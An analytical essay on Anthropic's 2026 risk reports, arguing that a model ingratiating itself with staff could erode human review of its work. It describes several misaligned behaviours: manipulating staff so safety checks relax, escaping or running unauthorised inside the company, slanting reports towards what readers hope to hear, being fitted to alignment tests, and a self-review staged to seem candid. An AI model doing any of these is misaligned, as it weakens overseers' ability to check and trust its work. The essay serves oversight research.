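Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a public assessment of this threat. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defines sabotage to include a model with powerful access manipulating an organisation's decision-making and so raising the risk of a later catastrophe, which is broad enough to cover influence over staff. Anthropic then assesses eight pathways. Two concern poor or sabotaged safety research, two concern hidden code and corrupted data that would affect future models, and two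 concern a model escaping or running unauthorised inside the company. The last two concern sabotage at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments.

Winning over Anthropic's own staff is not one of the eight, and according to thezvi the August report uses much the same list. Leaving it out is defensible if the list is meant to cover harms, because ingratiation is a means to several of them. A model could undermine safety research much more easily, for example, if nobody checked its work. But the company should then account for ingratiation when it estimates how well its safeguards will work. Anthropic wrote in February that serious harm would be very unlikely if people were heavily involved in reviewing the work of models that could not reliably carry out complex tasks. It called such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little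 human oversight. Staff who like an agent could come to review its work less, which would move the company from the first situation towards the second after the assessment was complete.

The April assessment of Mythos Preview treats the likelihood that the model attempts harm separately from the likelihood that an attempt succeeds. Ingratiation could connect the two, because a model's good reputation could lead staff to relax and make an attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of success is 1 in 10, for an overall risk of 1 in 10,000. If staff relax until half of all attempts would succeed, the risk rises fivefold even though the model is no more likely to attempt harm. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls. This sensible restriction makes the judgment of the people who do manage them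 more important.

The same assessment describes a check directly relevant to the first link. Before training, Anthropic examined the tasks it planned to use and asked, among other things, whether gaining influence would help a model earn a high reward. No task scored highly, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. Anthropic also listed sycophancy among the behaviours that training could reinforce directly. Its broader check for faulty tasks found and fixed many problems but missed others, and it had not measured that check's effectiveness. A search for tasks that reward influence could also miss pleasing behaviour that training selects for. If graders slightly prefer reports that confirm their expectations, training could reinforce that behaviour even if no single task appears to reward gaining influence.

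By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The first claim in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. thezvi notes that many of the other claims would fail if the first one were false. The first claim is less reassuring about selected pleasing, because a model can slant a report towards what its reader hopes to hear without any hidden reasoning.

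Anthropic now also holds a formal review before it uses a new model internally. For the unreleased Model 2, the company began with limited use in places with better controls. According to thezvi, the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Such consequential decisions are too rare for an experiment that needs 390 cases per arm, and the people making them may well work with Claude every day. A blind panel and a rule written beforehand would suit these decisions better.

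The August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Claude raised a concern, which thezvi shares, that the company's models may have become fitted to its alignment tests. A model can find real weaknesses in an argument, but Claude has a conflict of interest when it judges how dangerous Claude models are. Readers also have no independent way to tell a candid review from one that admits small faults to seem candid.

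Outside reviewers have no such conflict, but their value depends on their access and independence. Anthropic showed METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, all the redacted text from its 2025 pilot report (Anthropic, 2025). In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on the August assessment. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

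METR has also assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the assessment excluded "indirect undermining of human control", which could plausibly include staff gradually becoming less vigilant. To check for this, an outside reviewer would need the company's record of who extended each agent's permissions and why, and a sample of the work that staff had approved.
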